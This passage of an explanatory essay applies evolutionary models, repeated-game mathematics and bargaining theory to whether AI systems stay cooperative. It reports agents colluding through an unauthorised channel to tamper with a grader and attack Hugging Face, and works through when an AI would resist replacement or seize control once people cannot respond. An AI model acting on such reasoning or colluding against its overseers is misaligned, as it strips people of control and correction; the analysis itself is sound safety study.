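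The general benefits of helping people do not produce this result. If helpful systems make people richer and people then build more computers, unhelpful lineages can use those computers too. A lineage gains an advantage from helping only if people direct rewards to the copies that helped. Restoration after rare failures is a weak reward, and at these values of *p* and *c* it supports no help when targeting is less than about 86 per cent accurate. Rewards in normal times can support much more help. At 90 per cent accuracy, a reward worth 12.5 per cent of a copy's normal earnings would make it best for every copy to help.

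### How the incentive disappears

Growth in the number of AI systems can remove their incentive to help people without any change in technology. At 90 per cent accuracy, AI systems stop helping once self-restoration reaches about 6 per cent of what people can provide. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent. If the number of copies then grows a little over sixfold while people's total capacity for repairs stays the same, each copy can expect so little repair from people that it no longer benefits from helping them. In Lo and Zhao's model, this loss of help is permanent if the AI population can keep growing without people. If it cannot, failures reduce the population and some help may return.

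A lineage can also use resources to restore itself. When a unit of resources gives it more protection that way than through helping people, the fastest-growing lineage switches entirely from helping to restoring itself. A small improvement in technology can therefore reduce the share of resources that goes to helping people to zero.

People may also stop targeting. Judging which systems helped takes effort, and people who don't bother still share the benefits. In the model, targeting dies out if the benefits reach everyone equally. If people who target keep some of the benefit, targeting can survive, but only if enough people already do it.

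Even if the share of helpful copies is stable, it may be too small to keep people alive. In Lo and Zhao's equations, helpful copies raise human population growth, self-directed copies lower it, and both effects increase as the ratio of AI to people rises. If the two effects are equally strong per copy and have no upper limit, at least half of the copies must help, so 20 per cent would be too few. If fewer than half help, an AI population that can outgrow people without their help would eventually drive human numbers to zero. An AI population that cannot restore itself could not do this, because as people declined, fewer would be left to repair it, and it would shrink at the next failure.

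Luck also matters when the capacity to restore AI depends on how many people there are. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that started the same way but had different random failures. Within ten human generations, the helpful share had passed the level people needed in 52 per cent of the runs. In one successful run, five failures in the first human generation slowed the growth of AI and gave the human population time to grow. In a run with only one early failure, AI grew too fast and the human population declined.

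### When every copy makes the same choice

So far, each copy has chosen separately, which lets a lineage keep some helpers as insurance while the rest multiply. An appendix to Lo and Zhao's paper considers the opposite case, in which all the copies in a lineage take the same action in each generation. The lineage can then no longer mix the two, and natural selection favours either helping every time or never helping. Helping is the better choice when

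*p* ln[(*s* + *h*)/(1 − *s* + *h*)] + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *c*) ≥ 0

With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10, the second term is about −0.103. At 90 per cent accuracy and with no self-restoration, the first term is only 0.044, so none of the 8 per cent of copies that would have helped do so. With perfect targeting, a lineage that failed to help in the wrong generation would lose everything, and all its copies help.

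| Targeting | Self-restoration | Copies choose separately | Copies act as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | None | 20% help | All help |
| 90% accurate | None | 8% help | None help |
| Perfect | One tenth of human capacity | 10% help | None help |
| 90% accurate | One tenth of human capacity | None help | None help |

If copies act together and there is no self-restoration, full helpfulness requires targeting to be at least 99.4 per cent accurate. With perfect targeting, self-restoration of about 0.6 per cent of human capacity is enough to end full helpfulness, compared with about 20 per cent when copies choose separately. Real lineages probably fall between these extremes, but the comparison suggests that people need to judge AI systems much more accurately if copies act together.

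### What happens to installed helpfulness

Helpfulness that people install through well-judged penalties can erode once their control ends. In Lo and Zhao's model, the share of helpful systems then moves towards the level that the remaining incentives favour, regardless of where it started. This can be slow, and in their three simulations the median time to come within five percentage points of the final share ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations. In one simulation, the final share was too low for humans to survive.

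If the remaining incentives favour not helping, the least helpful type present takes over, so this erosion requires a less helpful variant. If one model with one fixed policy ran everywhere, selection would have no effect until somebody changed the model or a variant appeared. Uniform copies are therefore less prone to gradual erosion, but a sudden change is more likely to affect them all.

Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Nobody has a record of the kind of shared failure that *p* describes, and the value of *p* also depends on how long a generation lasts. When they tried 400,000 combinations of plausible-looking values, with no self-restoration, selection favoured enough help for human survival in 2.4 per cent of them. Adding a reward of 20 per cent in normal times raised that share to 36.4 per cent. Without the reward, more favourable ranges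 for the frequency of failures, the accuracy of targeting, the burden of helping and the amount of help people need raised the share to 99.7 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen, so they are not probabilities of survival.

The systems in the model also do not reason strategically. Even copies that "act as one" only take the same inherited action. A lineage with foresight might help people for as long as it needed them to restore it, while secretly preparing to restore itself. The results therefore apply better to AI systems that spread because of how they behave than to a planner like the one Bostrom describes.

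### Two large groups of agents

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the roughly 10,000 AI agents that found the solution worked towards this one goal within a structure that people had set up. Staff divided the agents into groups, gave the groups different versions of the problem, and encouraged them to try different approaches. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, but could send them only within their own group. Staff later used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and passed them on in new instructions. During the work, they also moved agents over from other problems and replaced the underlying model with a better-trained version.

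This shows that thousands of agents can divide up difficult work and combine the results. It is only weak evidence that copies would adopt a common aim by themselves, because people chose the aim and directed much of the exchange between groups.

The 2026 evaluation in which agents worked against their grader is better evidence on that point, because OpenAI had meant to keep those agents apart. The company let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many had tasks with no permitted solution, so they had a common interest in deceiving or tampering with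 the grader. They formed teams, assigned work and made rules about who could change shared files. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the intrusion into Hugging Face took part in it.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, adds that the agents did not free ride and often helped the group with no benefit to their own task. This is almost the reverse of cheating among rhizobia, because the agents cooperated with one another against the people running the test. The sacrifices were not always large, however. Recruiting agents looked for others with little budget left, and at least one argued that its recruit could no longer score anyway.

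The group was also less unified than one might expect from its size. Agents overwrote one another's work, and one accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

It is hard to say how much shared weights contributed. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal research model, but the rest, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. All faced the same kind of test and could read the same messages. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had sometimes included collaboration, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the training. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of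 the agent it was studying.

The 1,200 agents also do not show what a typical copy would do, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found the message board were often already looking for a way to cheat. The case shows that separate agents can organise themselves against human wishes when they have a common problem and a way to communicate, but not that these agents shared a lasting goal beyond the test.

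### Drexler's objection

The engineer Eric Drexler has long argued against picturing advanced AI as a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a future of many AI services, each performing a limited task such as translating a text, designing a part or checking a design. Together they could do anything a single superintelligent agent could, including developing better services, without any of them having a goal for the world as a whole. On this view, "the AI" is no more a single agent than the economy is, so it makes little sense to ask when it will betray people.

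Drexler later argued that people could make it difficult for such services to collude by using systems with different training and information, limiting what they remember and how they communicate, and having some check the work of others. Hammond and colleagues cite his 2019 work among the proposals for safer AI that implicitly depend on several systems. They also warn that a group may develop abilities or goals that none of its members has.

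The agents in OpenAI's evaluation had limited tasks and were supposed to work alone, much as Drexler's services would. They became an organised group anyway, which counts against assuming that an assembly of services will stay loose. But the group formed under conditions that Drexler advises against. Nearly all its members were copies of one model, they were all trying to get past the same grader, and they had found an unauthorised channel. The case is therefore better evidence for his advice on preventing collusion than for expecting people to follow it.

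The potato-rotting bacteria that attack once they are numerous have no leader or common plan, yet together they destroy the plant. A group of AI services could likewise do serious harm without becoming an agent.

### Deciding which description fits

Counting the copies does not settle whether they form one agent, but four things that people can check would help.

If copies of a model share weights and one update alters them all, a fault in the update reaches every copy, and so does a correction. People can also test whether isolated copies coordinate better with one another than with different models. Two products with different names may run on the same model, so the names don't show that the systems are independent.

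The overlap between systems' errors shows how independent they still are in practice. Suppose two systems each make 100 errors on the same 10,000 cases. If their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on about one case. If they are both wrong on 50, the second system would catch only half of the first one's errors, instead of about 99 per cent. Two different models can also share many errors if they learned from similar data.

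Incentives can unite AI systems, even ones that share no weights, when one gains from another's success. OpenAI's agents had separate tasks, but a general way to fool the grader would have helped all of them. If one copy's reward depends on finding another's mistakes, their interests conflict. People would still need to check that the copies do not agree to overlook each other's mistakes.

Shared memory lets a group outlast its members, because a copy that can read what earlier copies wrote can continue their work even if it has no memory of its own. In OpenAI's evaluation, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, including the most important coordinators of the intrusion, and activity soon fell. But the messages remained, and Wijk and colleagues report that a later set of agents found the board and adopted the signing method the earlier ones had developed.

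## Will the two sides meet again after a betrayal?

A partner that would gain by cheating today may hold back if its victim can retaliate tomorrow. This gives some reason for optimism about AI, since people and AI systems deal with each other many millions of times a day. Game theorists study the idea with the prisoner's dilemma, a simple game that also shows when the threat of retaliation fails to prevent cheating.

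### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns *R* (usually 3), and if both defect, each earns *P* (usually 1). If only one defects, the defector earns *T* (usually 5) and the other player earns *S* (usually 0). With these values, defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Two players who meet only once therefore both defect and earn 1 each, although both could have had 3.

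Now suppose that they may meet again. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. It is low if another meeting is unlikely or if the player cares little about the future. Suppose also that the partner cooperates until someone betrays it and then defects for good. A player who always cooperates earns

*R* + δ*R* + δ<sup>2</sup>*R* + … = *R*/(1 − δ)

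A player who defects from the start earns *T* once and *P* in every later round, which comes to *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ), which is the same as δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With the usual values, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and betrayal only 14.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton brought this reasoning into biology in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981). They focused on a more forgiving strategy, tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won a computer tournament against 13 other strategies, and then a second tournament with 62 entries. But its forgiveness raises the threshold for δ, because the other player can alternate between defecting and cooperating. Alternating beats steady cooperation unless δ is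 also at least (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), or about 0.67.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If everyone already defects, a lone cooperator does worse than the rest at any δ. Cooperation also breaks down when both players know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither risks losing future cooperation by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

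### Microbes and dying hosts

Axelrod and Hamilton pointed out that an organism doesn't need a brain to play such a game. A bacterium can respond to chemicals that its neighbours release, and it can inherit that response. It cannot recognise the individual that harmed it, but it doesn't have to if it always lives with the same partner. They gave the example of a green freshwater hydra that lives stably with its algae and passes them on through its eggs. Two related species do not pass algae on this way. According to older work they cite, algae infect animals of those species after they have weakened, and the infection brings signs of disease.

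They also predicted that a partner would change its behaviour as the relationship neared its end. A microbe that can spread to new hosts by infection should become more harmful when its present host is likely to die, because it would soon lose that host anyway. Their possible examples were gut bacteria that contribute to blood poisoning after a wound perforates the gut, and the yeast *Candida albicans*, which is usually harmless on the skin but can invade the body in sick or elderly people.

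Axelrod and Hamilton called these suggestions speculative, and both examples have simpler explanations. A perforated gut lets bacteria into places where they would do damage anyway, and a weak immune system no longer holds the yeast back. The virus lambda, which protects a healthy bacterium and bursts a damaged one, fits the prediction better because the virus itself changes its behavior.

### Cleaner fish

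The cleaner wrasse *Labroides dimidiatus* eats parasites off larger reef fish, known as its clients. But it prefers their protective mucus, and eating that harms them. A client that loses mucus jolts visibly, so researchers can count how often cleaners cheat. The client may then chase the cleaner or swim off, and some clients go to a different cleaner next time.

If the prospect of meeting again restrains cleaners, they should cheat less where they meet the same clients more often. *The shadow of the future affects cooperation in a cleaner fish* (Oates, Manica and Bshary, 2010) tested this with a related species, *Labroides bicolor*, which roams widely but spends most of its time in a small part of its range. On average, half of a fish's cleaning took place in 11 per cent of its range. Ten fish were each followed for eight half-hour sessions, and clients jolted less often in the busiest areas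 (*p* = 0.010). Client size and species did not explain the result. Clients were also no less likely to break off after a bite in the areas cleaners seldom visited, so greater tolerance there did not explain the extra cheating. The study is correlational, and it doesn't show what cue the fish use.

An audience can deter cheating, just as the prospect of meeting again can. In an experiment from Pinto's thesis, *Adjustments of levels of cooperation in cleaner wrasse Labroides dimidiatus* (2015), a cleaner and a client spent ten minutes together with a second client visible in the next tank and ten minutes with it hidden, and the order was reversed for half the pairs. Clients jolted less often when the bystander was visible (14 pairs, *p* = 0.006), although cleaners spent about the same time cleaning in both conditions. In a companion experiment, bystanders avoided cleaners whose clients jolted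 a lot.

Bshary and Grutter (2006), in *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism*, measured how often cleaners would pass up food they prefer to keep a second client. They replaced the clients with two plastic plates that carried prawn and fish flakes, which cleaners like less than prawn. For 12 cleaners, eating prawn from the first plate made both plates disappear. For another 12, only the first plate disappeared. The first group ate only flakes from the first plate in a median of 7 trials out of 20, compared with 1.5 in the second group. The threat of losing the second plate made cleaners avoid prawn more often, but even after training, the typical cleaner ate it in most trials.

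Cleaners can also exploit bystanders. *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* (Binning, Rey and colleagues, 2017) describes individuals that attract larger fish by stroking small clients with their fins, and then bite the larger fish.

Most clients cannot cheat the cleaner, so cleaning is not a true prisoner's dilemma. Pinto notes that biologists had found no partnership between species that met all the assumptions of the repeated game. The equations therefore show what repetition can do in principle, and something similar does happen in nature among these fish.

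One study suggests that future meetings matter less than the victim's ability to respond. *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* (Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues, 2026) models a cleaner and a client that meet only once, but the client can leave at any moment. As the cleaner removes parasites, the client has less reason to put up with bites, so the cleaner does best by biting less and less. In the paper's filmed encounters where a client jolted at least twice, the wait between the first and second jolts was longer than the wait for the first, by 38 per cent in the territorial species and 88 per cent in the roaming one. By contrast, people in repeated games with a known end usually cooperate less as the end approaches.

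### When the victim cannot respond

All of this assumes that a victim can still do something after the betrayal. Suppose instead that the betrayal removes the other side's power to punish, and that the betrayer then earns 4 in every later round instead of 1. Betrayal is now worth 5 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Subtracting the value of cooperating, 3/(1 − δ), leaves

(2 − δ)/(1 − δ)

This is positive for every δ below 1, so no amount of concern for the future sustains cooperation.

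| Weight on the next round (δ) | Always cooperate | Betray a partner that can retaliate | Betray a partner that cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 41.0 |

When the betrayed side can no longer respond, patience makes betrayal more attractive. The betrayer gains about 2.4 more than it would by cooperating at δ = 0.3, and 11 more at δ = 0.9, because a more patient betrayer gives more weight to later gains. An AI system that cares about the distant future is therefore safer than a short-sighted one only while people can still respond.

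Repetition protects a partner only while that partner, or someone acting for it, can still make betrayal worse than cooperation. If the betrayer gets *V* in each later round, its δ must be at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *V*) for the protection to work. With *T* = 5 and *R* = 3, a weakened victim that can hold the betrayer to 2.5 is still protected if the betrayer's δ is at least 0.8. Protection ends once *V* reaches 3, because the betrayer then gets as much in later rounds as it would have by cooperating.

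An attempt at betrayal may also fail. If the victim then retaliates as before, the betrayer gets 1 in each later round, compared with 4 after a successful betrayal and 3 for cooperating. A betrayer with a chance *p* of success can therefore expect 1 + 3*p* in each later round. For a very patient player, the attempt is worthwhile when *p* is above two thirds, which is the planner's threshold from earlier with these payoffs.

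### Which dealings with AI repeat

Customers use a chatbot repeatedly, but the penalty for its bad behaviour often falls on someone other than the model. A customer who gets bad advice can switch to a competitor. The company then loses income, but the model changes only if the company retrains or replaces it. The repeated game is therefore mainly between customers and companies. It improves the model's behaviour only as far as companies notice what customers dislike and can train the model to stop doing it.

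Developers also test models repeatedly and can respond to what they find, but a model that can tell tests from real use may behave well only in the tests.

Even a serious betrayal can leave people able to respond. Anthropic could still add monitors and change its models' training after they broke into real computer systems. But after an irreversible seizure of control, people could not retrain the system, switch it off or warn the next customer, so that case would be like the last column of the table. Any years of good service before the seizure would have come under different incentives, because people could still respond then.

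A cleaner fish is also restrained by bystanders, which can avoid it if they see it cheat. An AI system that took control from everyone would leave no one free to avoid it. Other AI systems might still be able to respond if they were independent of the first and had some reason to object.

The change from one game to the other could be gradual. Each time people hand over a job they would need in order to resist, *V* rises a little. For a system with δ = 0.9 that compares cooperation with immediate betrayal, cooperating stays the better choice until *V* passes about 2.8, so people could not predict the betrayal from its earlier good behaviour.

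### The last round before replacement

Companies regularly replace their models, and a model due for replacement may be in its last round. If it cares only about what it can achieve itself, its δ is close to zero, and defecting earns 5 instead of 3. An uncertain date helps, because a model with a 10 per cent chance of being replaced in each round can still have a δ as high as 0.9. Announcing the date far in advance creates a known last round, from which cooperation can unravel.

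The calculation changes if the model values what its successors achieve. If it counts their gains at a fraction *v* of its own and otherwise has a δ of 0.9, its effective weight on the next round is 0.9*v*, which is above 0.5 when *v* is more than about 0.56. This keeps the model cooperative only if people would respond to its betrayal by treating its successors worse, for example by giving them less access. But as in Bostrom's example, a model that cares about its successors may also have less to lose from a failed attempt.

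A model may try to prevent its own replacement. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that companies will want to shut down or retrain even a partly misaligned system, because a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less than one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist. If Boudry is right that current models do not care about their own survival, they lack that reason.

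Cleaner fish behave well late in an encounter because the client can leave after any bite. Developers could partly remedy the problem in the same way, by dividing a model's last weeks of work into small steps and being ready to stop it after each one, so that even the final task contains many rounds. This works only if no single step is large enough to take away the developers' power to stop the model.

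### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

If conflict would be so destructive, the two sides might be expected to agree on terms that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, asks why states sometimes fail to do this. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Fearon's two main reasons are that rational states have private information about their strength and resolve, which they are tempted to misrepresent, and that they cannot always commit to keeping an agreement. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) develops the second reason and shows how a rapid shift in power can lead to war.

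Suppose that people and an AI system are dividing resources worth 100, and that a conflict would destroy 20 and leave 80 to the winner. If they fought today, the AI would win with probability 0.3. Fighting is worth 0.7 × 80 = 56 to people and 0.3 × 80 = 24 to the AI, so any division that gives people between 56 and 76 is better for both than fighting.

Now suppose that the AI's chance of winning will rise to 0.7 next year, and that nearly all the resources will arrive after that. Fighting will then be worth 56 to the AI, so it will accept no less, and people can expect at most 44. People would do better to fight today, when they can expect 56. The AI would gladly promise them 60 permanently, since it would keep 40 and can expect only 24 from fighting now. But next year it could break the promise and demand more, and people know this. So the two sides may fight even though both would prefer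 the promised division.

Peace is possible in this example only if the AI's chance of winning rises by no more than 20/80, or 25 percentage points. In general, the expected gain in fighting power must not exceed what a war would destroy. If power shifts slowly, the two sides can adjust the terms a little at a time, but a fast shift gives the declining side a reason to strike first.

This kind of conflict doesn't arise between a pea plant and its rhizobia, because a plant cannot attack bacteria now for fear of what they will be able to do next year. It requires foresight on at least one side. With AI systems, people's foresight starts the conflict, and an AI that foresees their attack may try to act first.

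Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies this theory to AI with broadly human abilities and finds both kinds of failure especially likely. AI capabilities are hard to measure, people cannot easily see how the systems work, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. In the example, if people put their chance of winning at 0.7 and the AI puts its chance at 0.6, people will insist on 56 and the AI on 48. These demands total 104, so no division of 100 satisfies both.

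Humans and AI systems would also find it hard to agree on limits to a conflict. Human enemies can sometimes settle on rules such as sparing each other's cities, because each side has cities to lose. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, which leaves fewer obvious limits for the two sides to settle on.

AI might also make promises easier to trust. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* lists the ability to make credible commitments among the things machine intelligence could change. If people could read a system's code and confirm that it would keep an agreement, the shift in power would matter less. They would also need to know that it could not alter itself or build a successor without the same commitment. As the Mythos 5 case showed, today's methods for reading a model's internal activity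 are far from providing that assurance.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein propose a way around the problem. They model people and AI systems as two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. Under current law, an AI is property that its owner may delete at will, and the state will back the owner. In their model, this produces a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does.

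Promising not to attack does not help, because a court could not enforce the agreement once one side had destroyed the other and there was "no one left in the aftermath to sue". They also don't think a right not to be switched off would be enough to protect AI systems, since people could not credibly promise to respect it as the systems became more capable.

They suggest instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for certain harms, as companies can. An AI might then sell people a cancer treatment in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce and would leave both sides better off. The gains would add up over many deals, and an attack would end them. A system with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it from lesser offences.

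In the earlier calculation, trade would have to make cooperating worth more to the AI than the 4 it gets in every round after a successful seizure. Suppose trade raises the value of cooperating from 3 to 4.5. If the temptation stays at 5, the threshold becomes (5 − 4.5)/(5 − 4), or 0.5. Cooperation is possible again even though people could not punish a seizure, because the AI would lose the trade. If trade raised the value of cooperating only to 3.9, no δ below 1 would be enough.

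Whether trade can be worth that much depends on what people have to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely partly on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 100 machine parts or inspect 20, and a person can design one or inspect two. In the time each takes to inspect one part, the AI could design five and the person could design half of one. The AI therefore gains if it trades the person fewer than five designs for an inspection.

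The comparative advantage argument requires the AI's time to be scarce. If the AI can run another copy to do the inspections using few extra resources, the advantage of hiring a person shrinks. The argument also compares trading only with not trading, which leaves out the option of seizing what people have. An AI might gain more from taking the land and electricity that people use than from anything they could sell it.

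Trade could also speed up the shift in power by letting an AI earn computing power through contracts. In the bargaining example, a rise of more than 25 percentage points made people prefer an early fight. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that AI systems would use their rights to gain power, but judge that the incentives for peace would outweigh it. They are more likely to be right if the gains from trade grow at least as fast as the gains from a successful attack.

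They limit their proposal to AI systems of moderate power, which have some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk in a conflict. They expect this range to be wide and to include some systems well beyond human ability. Systems above this range could reliably overpower humanity, and may need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking. A contract offers such a system nothing it wants, so cooperating is again worth 3 and a seizure is worth 4. In Mohseni's bargaining model, the outcome likewise depends on alignment once people have too little to offer.

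## What can the weaker side withhold or punish?

Trade protects people only while they have something an AI system needs, and the threat of retaliation protects them only while they can carry it out. Both kinds of leverage matter whether the partner is a bacterium shaped by natural selection or an AI that plans ahead. People could lose both even if the AI's goals stayed the same.

### Partners that became unnecessary

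Mitochondria, which release energy from food in most complex cells, descend from bacteria that settled inside another cell more than a billion years ago. Most of their genes have since moved to the host cell's nucleus, so the host controls the mitochondria but still needs them. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* describes an exception, *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the guts of animals in which researchers found no mitochondrial genes. Biologists had long believed that no complex cell could live without at least a reduced version of a mitochondrion.

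In most complex cells, mitochondria help build iron–sulphur clusters, which many proteins need to work. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* acquired bacterial genes for building these clusters elsewhere in the cell. They probably did so before losing their mitochondria, according to *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata*, because a free-living relative, *Paratrimastix pyriformis*, has both the bacterial genes and a reduced mitochondrion.

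*Paratrimastix* still needs its reduced mitochondrion for another service, supplying chemical units that help it make the amino acid methionine. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* (Novák, Treitli and colleagues, 2023) reports three species with no mitochondria and dates the loss to about 100 million years ago. All three also lack this way of making methionine. Their ancestors may have lost it after moving into animals' guts, although Novák and colleagues have no clear evidence of the connection. If so, replacing one service did not end the partnership, and the mitochondrion disappeared only when the cell needed none of its services. Plants that gave up their root fungi also rarely lasted long without another source of nutrients.

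Horses lost their usefulness much faster. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) reports that the United States had 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915 and 3.1 million in 1960, a fall of 88 per cent, as machines took over farming and transport one job at a time. Early tractors could plough but could not work among growing crops (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*). A model introduced in 1924 could do both, and rubber tyres later made tractors better at hauling. Between 1915 and 1960, the cropland that fed horses and mules shrank from about 93 million acres to 5 million, and farmers used the freed land to grow food and fibre for people.

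Horse numbers had recovered to about 9.2 million by 2003, according to the estimate Kilby considers most complete. Most are companions or used for recreation, so people now keep horses largely because they like them. That has restored the population to only about a third of its 1915 size.

These comparisons put people in the position of the mitochondrion or the horse, and the AI in that of the cell or the farmer. But unlike horses, people own land, make laws, go on strike and sabotage machines. Mohseni's model helps show how far such powers could protect people whose work AI no longer needs.

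### A peaceful bargain can still be a loss

Mohseni distinguishes what people had before AI from what they would have if bargaining with it failed. People can refuse any deal that is worse for them than no deal, but they may still have to accept one that leaves them worse off than they were before AI. Even if there is no war, an AI that outbids people for land, energy and materials reduces what they would have without a deal.

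In the model, people and the AI divide one unit of resources. If people get a share *x*, their payoff is

1 − e<sup>−*sx*</sup>

where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources (*x* = 1) and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 0.632. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people need only a tenth of them to be as well off as before, because *sx* is again 1.

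Suppose that people need at least 5 per cent of the resources to keep working, that the AI can produce nothing without them, and that failing to agree would leave them with a payoff of 0.316, half of what they had before AI. An AI with all the bargaining power will offer exactly 5 per cent, because its dependence on people only gives it a reason to keep them working. Their payoff is then 0.393, which is better than no deal but 38 per cent less than they had before AI.

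### How much an AI would pay for help

Let θ be the AI's independence, the fraction of its full output that it could produce with all the resources and no people. If it gives people a share *x* in return for their help, it produces 1 − *x* of what it could produce with their help and all the resources. An AI that cares nothing for people therefore gains from the deal only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ, so it will give them less than 1 − θ. If people need a share *x<sub>h</sub>* to be as well off as before, both sides can gain only when

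θ < 1 − *x<sub>h</sub>*

The share must also be large enough to keep people working. With *s* = 10, *x<sub>h</sub>* is 0.1, and the limits are as follows.

| AI's independence (θ) | Limit on the share it would give people | People's payoff at that limit (0.632 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.993 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.865 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.632 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.393 |

The AI's capability does not appear in this condition. An AI that is a thousand times as productive gains a thousand times as much from human help, but it could also produce a thousand times as much alone.

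When the condition holds, a good bargain is possible, but people may still get a worse one. In Mohseni's example, AI becomes more independent and gains bargaining power at the same time, and people need a third of the resources to stay as well off as before. A good bargain remains possible until the AI is about 67 per cent independent, but its bargaining power leaves people worse off than before at about 34 per cent. Competition between AI systems for human partners could raise people's share towards the limit but not above it.

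Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, is more hopeful because of comparative advantage. In Smith's example, an hour of computing power could produce $1,000 as a doctor or $2,000 as an engineer, so it makes sense to leave the patient to a human doctor who produces only $200 an hour. Smith argues that this remains true however much computing power there is, as long as someone still has to choose how to use it.

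Smith also explains how the argument could fail. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed city land and human care that had become more valuable for other purposes. People and AI both need energy. If the energy and land that support the doctor for an hour could instead run computers that produce $300 of value, the computers' owner could outbid the doctor for those resources, even though the doctor is still the best choice for seeing the patient.

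Smith thinks this outcome is unlikely, because chips are hard to build for reasons other than energy and because governments would probably intervene. He reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026 with a new introduction that presented it as an argument for limiting the energy and land that data centres use. Comparative advantage implies that people add something to production, so θ is below 1, but under Mohseni's condition they stay as well off as before only if what they add is worth more than the share they need.

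### Punishment and law

People who have too little to offer may still be able to punish. Let γ be the loss they could impose on the AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its full output. Mohseni finds that an AI that does not care about people will agree to leave them better off than before only if

*x<sub>h</sub>* < 1 − θ + γ

For a fully independent AI, this means γ must be greater than *x<sub>h</sub>*. Suppose people need 10 per cent of the resources and could destroy 20 units of output. If the AI produces 100 units, they could destroy 20 per cent of its output, which is enough to protect them. If it produces 1,000 units, they could destroy only 2 per cent, which is too little. Even where the threat works, Mohseni does not call the relationship a mutualism, because the AI would be better off without people.

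People can also use the power to halt AI development as leverage, but the commitment problem can lead them to halt it even when both sides would gain from continuing. In one of Mohseni's examples, this happens in 65 per cent of the cases tested when the AI's alignment is 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in 86 per cent when it is 0.8. A moderately aligned AI gives people a better deal at first, so they have more to lose if it becomes stronger. The wasteful halts disappear once alignment reaches 0.998.

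Law can help by adding to the losses an AI would face. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mohseni discusses, hopes that people could live on income from their property under laws that AI systems also accept. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems property and contracts of their own, which a court could take away. Mohseni replies that something else has to enforce the law once people no longer can. The enforcer would have to be either another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about people, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which Mohseni counts as a form of alignment.

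This reply overlooks the possibility that AI systems might enforce the law for their own reasons. If they rely on property rights with one another, they may not want to set a precedent by robbing people. That would protect people without requiring any AI to care about them. But the protection would fail if AI systems could agree to exclude people from the rules, and human legal systems have often protected the property of some groups while denying that protection to others.

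### When only alignment is left

Consider an AI that needs nothing from people and that they cannot punish. In Mohseni's model, α is its alignment, the weight it gives to people's payoff, and 1 − α is the weight it gives to its own goal. Its capability, κ, is how much it achieves towards that goal with one unit of resources. If it leaves people the share *x* that makes them as well off as before, it gives up κ*x* of its own output and people get their former payoff, *b*. It prefers this to giving them nothing only if α*b* > (1 − α)κ*x*, which means

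α > κ*x* / (κ*x* + *b*)

With *x* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.632, alignment must be above about 0.61 when κ is 10, 0.94 when κ is 100 and 0.99 when κ is 1,000. These minimums hold however the two sides bargain. An AI with all the bargaining power would need alignment of at least 0.73 at κ = 10, because it might prefer to give people something, but less than they had before.

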